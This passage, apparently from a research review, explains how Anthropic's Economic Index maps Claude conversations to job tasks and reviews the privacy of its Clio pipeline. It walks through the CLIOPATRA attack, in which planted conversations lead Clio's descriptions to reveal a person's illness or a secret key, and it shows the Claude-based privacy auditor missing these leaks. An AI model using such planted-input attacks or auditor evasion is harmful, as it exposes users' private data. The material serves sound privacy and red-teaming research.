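The Index infers an occupation from the task, not from the user's job, and the two can differ. A survey that Anthropic launched in April 2026 linked the answers of about 9,700 people to as many as 20 of each person's recent sessions. Managers made up 23% of the respondents, but management tasks accounted for 4% of sessions. Managers may be more willing to answer surveys, but the gap is also consistent with managers using Claude mostly for writing, analysis and other tasks that O*NET lists under different jobs.

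OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT matched a sample of users to publicly available employment data and gave the researchers only aggregate results. It also labels individual messages as asking, doing or expressing, rather than assigning one pattern to a whole conversation. Microsoft's 2025 Copilot study has no data on users' jobs, but it labels the user's goal and the AI's action separately. Such labels would help the Index most in education, which accounted for 15% of Claude.ai use in November 2025. Appel and colleagues attribute most of that use to coursework help and the preparation of teaching materials. Since January 2026, the Index's data have also shown how much of each task's use is for work, coursework or personal purposes. This separates many students from teachers, though it still relies on Claude's judgement.

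A transcript also can't show whether anyone used the result. The June edition sorts outputs into more than 30 types, such as emails, recipes and apps, and found at least one output in 93% of chat and Cowork conversations. The survey asks directly about effects on work, and 86% of respondents reported gains in speed, but these are their own impressions.

The estimates of time and education, along with the number of tokens a conversation uses, help separate simple requests from expert ones. Claude doesn't have to estimate token counts, but they are only a rough guide to the value of the work. Conversations matched to pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens as those matched to statistical assistants' tasks, although pharmacists earn nearly three times as much.

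O*NET describes American jobs, but the Index applies it worldwide. When Anthropic calculates the average value of tasks on Claude, it uses the wages of US workers even for conversations in India or Brazil. Categories built from requests can cover work that O*NET lacks, but they change with each run of Clio and have no official wage or employment figures.

Claude users are not representative of the workforce, and a larger sample of them would not fix this remaining problem. About 30% of survey respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations, which make up 4% of US employment, and only 12% of respondents were women. The Claude.ai samples cover individual plans, so they may miss people who use Claude through an employer's account. The API data add business use, but only of Claude and without a breakdown by country.

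### From usage to "observed exposure"

These limits also affect research that uses the Index to study jobs. Appel and colleagues note that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used the Index's automation and augmentation data in their 2025 study of US employment. Anthropic has built its own measure, observed exposure, to estimate how much of an occupation's work people already do with Claude.

The calculation begins with ratings by Eloundou and colleagues (2023) of whether a language model could at least double the speed of each O*NET task, alone or with extra software. A task counts as covered if the rating says this is possible and the Index shows enough work-related use. Full automation then gets a weight of 1 and augmentation a weight of 0.5. In outline:

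observed exposure = sum over tasks of (share of working time × weight)

A task that fills 20% of a worker's time adds 20 percentage points to the occupation's exposure if it is fully automated, 10 if users only work on it with Claude, and nothing if it falls below the threshold. Computer programmers had the highest exposure, at 75%. About 30% of workers were in occupations with no exposure, including cooks and lifeguards.

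Assigning conversations to the wrong task can distort the results more than mislabelling them as automation. If the weight rises in proportion to the automated share, the four-point difference between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 changes the weight by only 0.02. But a batch of misassigned conversations can push a task over the threshold and add 10 or 20 points to a job's score. The ratings limit the effect of some of these errors, since conversations wrongly matched to pruning trees add nothing to exposure. They make no difference when Claude confuses two computing tasks that a model could do equally well. The first Index's two methods agreed much less about individual occupations than about broad groups, so rankings of similar jobs should be treated with particular caution.

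Errors can also hide an effect on employment. Anthropic compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among workers with no exposure, and found no clear change in the gap since the release of ChatGPT. It estimates that the comparison could detect a difference of about one percentage point. If 10% of the workers in each group really belonged in the other, the measured difference would be only 80% of the true one. Unemployment among exposed workers would then have to rise by about 1.25 points more than in the other group before the comparison could detect it.

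## Testing the privacy safeguards, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic publishes the Index's data, so the data must not reveal what any particular person told Claude. Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly. It includes anything that could identify an individual, a small group such as a village of 100 people, or an organisation such as a business with 15 staff. Clio has four layers of protection:

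1. The prompt for summarising a conversation tells Claude to leave out private details.
2. Clio drops clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts.
3. The prompt for naming and describing clusters again tells Claude to leave out private details.
4. A privacy auditor, which is a Claude model with a prompt for rating how private a text is, reads the finished descriptions, and Clio removes any that reveal too much.

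Clio meets neither k-anonymity nor differential privacy, the two best-known formal privacy standards. Under k-anonymity, every person in a released dataset must look the same as at least k − 1 others on any details that could identify them, such as age and postcode. Under differential privacy, adding or removing any one record must make very little difference to the probability of any result. Tamkin and colleagues considered both difficult to apply because Clio produces rich text, and there is no obvious way to add random noise to a sentence as one can to a count.

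Anthropic instead stacked four imperfect safeguards and measured how much private information got through. It acknowledges that the safeguards could fail together, which is plausible because three of them depend on Claude recognising private details.

### The 2024 test

The privacy auditor rates text from 1 to 5. Text that scores 1 identifies a person, and text that scores 2 identifies a specific group or organisation, such as a named start-up. Text that scores 3 narrows the possibilities to a few thousand people, for example when a user invites relatives to visit them in Springfield, Ohio. Anthropic considers scores of 3 and above acceptable.

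Tamkin and colleagues ran the auditor on a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations at three points in the pipeline. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries. Nearly all the cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4. The summary prompt therefore removed most of the private information, but about 75 summaries still contained some, which the later layers had to keep out of the results.

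The zero leak rate is an imprecise estimate because there are far fewer clusters than conversations. With 100 conversations per cluster, the figure in the paper's cost estimate, the sample would have produced only about 50 descriptions. Finding no leaks in 50 descriptions is consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 6%.

The result also depends on the auditor's accuracy. Tamkin and colleagues tested it on 607 real cluster descriptions without private information and 630 descriptions to which they had added fictional details such as names, addresses and financial information. The auditor classified 98% of the 1,237 correctly, so it is good at spotting details that plainly identify someone. Descriptions that give something away only to a reader who already knows a few facts about the person are harder to catch. The test on 5,000 conversations also measured only accidental leaks, since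 nobody was trying to make Clio reveal anything.

### Who can see the conversations

When Anthropic uses Clio for research, its employees cannot access the raw conversations, according to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* The conversations stay in a restricted environment, where a small number of authorised staff can open individual records for purposes such as enforcing the usage policy.

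In safety investigations, Clio runs without the minimum cluster sizes or the privacy auditor, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. In one case, Clio found a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords on a single topic, spread across many accounts. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff concluded that the accounts were acting together and removed them. They could not have done this if Clio always hid which accounts were in a cluster. Anthropic applies the privacy layers to research runs but can turn them off, so users have to trust the company to keep research runs separate from safety investigations.

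### The CLIOPATRA attack

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested what a deliberate attacker could achieve. The paper appeared in March 2026, and NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted it for its 2026 proceedings. Kairouz works at Google Research and also co-authored URANIA, a Google alternative to Clio.

The attacker in the threat model wants to learn which illness a particular person discussed with Claude. The attacker already knows the person's age, gender and at least one symptom, perhaps from the internet or a friend, and knows how Clio works, including which models it uses. They can open a few accounts to add their own conversations to the data Clio analyses, and they can read the published cluster descriptions. They try to make Clio mention the person's illness in one of those descriptions.

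The researchers attacked a local copy of Clio rather than Anthropic's live system. Claude 3 Haiku wrote the copy's summaries and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote its cluster descriptions. The researchers generated 100 synthetic medical chats, placed each one in a sample with 1,000 public chats from WildChat, and attacked it there. An attacker who knew one symptom inferred the illness in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 guessing from the same facts without seeing Clio's output.

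A more cautious version of the attack named an illness only when a cluster description revealed it. It named one for 17 of the 100 chats and was right every time. The paper's headline figure of "up to 65%" comes from running this version on a copy of Clio that used Qwen models. Claude gave the strongest protection of the four model families tested.

The attack became less effective as the sample grew. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the cautious version identified the illness in 26 of the 100 chats with 1,000 public chats in the sample, in 8 with 10,000 and in 2 with 100,000. It made no wrong inferences at the largest size, although two cases are too few to show how reliable it is. The exposed share would probably be even lower in the Index's much larger samples. But Annamalai and colleagues argue that privacy has to hold for every user, including unusual ones, so exposing even a few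 people is a serious failure.

The attack can succeed only if the summaries keep the relevant details. Although the prompt forbids identifying information, 49 of Haiku's 100 summaries revealed the illness and 53 revealed the person's gender. This is consistent with the 1.5% from 2024, because a summary about a woman with a kidney infection fits so many people that it would score well on the auditor's scale.

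The same reasoning helps explain why the auditor failed to catch the attack. Annamalai and colleagues gave it 163 cluster descriptions, produced with the four model families, from which the attack had extracted an illness. It flagged none of them and gave 57.7% the top score of 5. Using Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor made no difference. The auditor's explanations were that the descriptions contained no names or places and that the medical details were generic. That is a reasonable judgement of the text alone, but the descriptions leak information only to a reader who knows whom to look for, and the auditor lacks that reader's background knowledge.

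This may not count as a leak by Clio's own standard, because Clio's prompts list names, locations and contact details, but not illnesses. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the Clio paper promises much broader protection. They also tried the attack on secret keys, which give a program access to an online service and are more clearly private. The attack extracted the key from 56 of 100 made-up coding chats. However, these chats included explicit requests for Claude to reproduce the key unchanged, which probably helped keep it in the summary.

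### Anthropic's response and the 2026 audit

Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack to Anthropic, which replied promptly. Anthropic commented on how feasible the threat model was and acknowledged the overall risk from such attacks. It said it was exploring better filters for sensitive content in both the summaries and the cluster descriptions, as well as tighter limits on access to Clio.

In August 2026, Anthropic (2026) described a pilot in which three outside groups used Clio for their own studies: a lab at Stanford, a lab at Oxford, and METR. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. METR studied Claude Code, while the other two studied Claude.ai. The researchers wrote the questions but did not run Clio on Claude data or see any conversations. Anthropic's staff read every cluster description before sharing the results, which added a human check to the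 four privacy layers from 2024. Anthropic then released the results to the public.

The company also arranged an audit by the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London. It gave the Imperial team the cluster descriptions, a written threat model, $1,000 in Claude credits and two weeks to identify users. Anthropic reports that the team reidentified no one and found no violation of the threat model. The team did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the description contained phrases specific to that software. Anthropic doesn't consider this a privacy violation, since the link reveals nothing about an identifiable person or group. It still plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases, and run the Imperial team's method on future releases.

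The threat model follows draft European guidelines in requiring that nobody can use the published data to single out a person, match them to information held elsewhere or draw a specific conclusion about them. The requirement also covers small groups and companies. The attacker is a "motivated intruder", the UK data regulator's term for a competent person who will use any public source. Anthropic assumes that this person also has the most capable AI models and knows how Clio works.

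But the attacker in this threat model works only from published data. Anthropic also considered attackers who plant conversations, and judged this possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. Such an attacker would not know the study's question or dates in advance. The planted conversations would have to be picked in a random sample of a very large volume of traffic, form a big enough cluster, and pass automated and human review. Anthropic also considered a malicious researcher, and concluded that the risk was minor because it reviews study designs and does a trial run of every study on WildChat.

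Annamalai and colleagues object that this doesn't rule out their attack. Anthropic assessed planted conversations and malicious researchers separately, but a researcher, or an acquaintance of one, could know the study's design and plant conversations to suit it. They add that Clio's privacy now depends mainly on how hard it is to insert many conversations. They cite Anthropic's own September 2026 report on misuse as evidence that malicious actors do this routinely.

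The audit and the attack don't contradict each other because they test different things. The audit is good evidence that the three released datasets don't expose users to someone who only reads the data. CLIOPATRA shows that Clio's automatic layers can fail when someone tampers with the input, but the experiment did not reproduce Claude's full traffic or Anthropic's human review.

Annamalai and colleagues tested a version of the attack that disguises the leak. With Claude models, it cut the share of descriptions containing the target's age, gender or symptoms from 100% to about 15%, but still extracted the illness from 25 of 100 chats. Such descriptions would be harder for a person to spot, but the researchers did not test them on human reviewers.

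### URANIA and the cost of a guarantee

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, describe a system similar to Clio that provides differential privacy from start to finish. The formal definition compares two datasets, x and x′, that differ by one conversation. A process M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results E:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 0.1, including a conversation can multiply the probability of any result by at most about 1.1, while ε = 5 allows a factor of 148. The δ is a small allowance for exceptions to this limit.

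URANIA summarises and embeds conversations much as Clio does, then proceeds differently:

1. It finds cluster centres with a version of k-means that adds random noise.
2. It adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips clusters that fall below a minimum.
3. A model picks up to five keywords for each of several conversations in the cluster, from a fixed list of about 200. URANIA adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent keywords.
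4. A model writes the description from those keywords alone.

The model that writes the description never receives a conversation or a summary, so planted instructions can't make it reveal one. The guarantee holds even if a model fails to follow its instructions about private details.

Liu and colleagues compared URANIA with a simplified copy of Clio on a public dataset of chatbot conversations to measure how much URANIA's privacy protection reduced the quality of its results. In the table, total ε is the sum of the ε values for all the steps, and topic coverage is the share of the Clio copy's topics that URANIA also found.

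| Total ε | Topic coverage | Model judges preferring URANIA |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 91% | Not tested |
| 17 | 72% | 62% |
| 14 | 46% | 65% |
| 8 | 27% | 69% |
| 5 | 8% | 64% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the loosest of the four noisy settings to about 300 at the strictest. Lowering ε from 17 to 14 reduced the number of clusters by only 11% but topic coverage by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the noisy clustering systematically drops certain kinds of conversation. If so, an index of occupations could lose the rarer ones.

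The descriptions also became vaguer. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the Clio copy put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while URANIA put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", possibly because the keyword list did not include "Russian". Model judges still preferred URANIA's descriptions in most comparisons, but Liu and colleagues think the lost detail might bother people more. When a model scored the descriptions separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5.

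URANIA's guarantee applies to each conversation rather than to each user, so for someone with 20 conversations in the sample, the effective ε can be 20 times as high.

Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on URANIA. With ε = 25 and Claude models, the cautious attacker's answers were right 48% of the time, compared with 100% against Clio. The noise sometimes put an unrelated illness in a description, so the attacker could no longer trust the descriptions. At ε = 50, the answers were right 65% of the time. Neither setting gives a meaningful formal guarantee, since e^25 is about 72 billion.

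How much privacy protection reduces a system's usefulness also depends on what an analyst wants to know. In *SHIP*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent answer factual questions about WildChat using only the output of different private systems. At ε = 10, it answered 7% correctly with URANIA and 59% with SHIP, their own method, which labels each conversation on several attributes and releases an artificial table with similar statistics. The result suggests that labels preserve countable details better than cluster descriptions. It isn't a general ranking, because Chen and colleagues designed SHIP for such questions, while URANIA is meant for open-ended exploration.

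More data also helps, because noise that would hide a small cluster hardly affects a large one. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) applied URANIA to 2.1 million conversations in which people created or edited images with Google's Gemini. It produced about 800 clusters with a total ε of at most 0.04, so one conversation could change the probability of any result by only about 4%. It also reports noisy totals for fixed multiple-choice questions about the conversations. Even with this much data, there was too much noise to compare some measures precisely, such as word counts.

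### What applies to the Index's fixed labels

The wording of O*NET's tasks is fixed in advance, so a user's secrets can't end up in the Index's task labels. An attacker couldn't extract an illness from a task label the way CLIOPATRA does from a cluster description, and the auditor's failure to spot such leaks matters much less for these labels. The 2024 test and the Imperial audit both examined written descriptions, so they provide little evidence about the privacy of the task counts.

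Counts can still reveal information. Annamalai and colleagues consider open-ended extraction unlikely in OpenAI's system for studying ChatGPT, which also uses fixed labels, but they warn that a rare combination of labels could single out a conversation. Planted chats could also help a group reach the minimum size with few real users in it.

In the Index, this risk is greatest where tasks are broken down by country, because a group can have as few as five accounts. Anthropic's argument that attackers wouldn't know when to act is also weaker for the Index, because it now samples every day.

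Readers can sometimes work out a suppressed figure by subtraction. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations with 70% "low" frustration and 29% "medium", which leaves one "high" conversation. As in its earlier data releases, the company counts such an inference as a privacy harm only if it helps someone learn about an identifiable person, small group or organisation.

Differential privacy would degrade task counts much less than written descriptions. If each conversation adds one to a single task's count, the standard method with ε = 1 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 conversations. That is about 9% of the count for a task with 15 conversations and negligible for one with 1,000. Protecting all of a user's conversations, for users with up to 20 each, would take 20 times as much noise, or about 28 conversations. That is more than the counts for the rarest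 tasks, but it would barely change the counts for common ones. Further breakdowns, such as by country, would need either more noise or a higher total ε.

The Index's request-based categories have written descriptions, so CLIOPATRA is directly relevant to them. But the country data has a 250-account minimum for these categories, so an attacker would probably need far more accounts than the small number Annamalai and colleagues assume.
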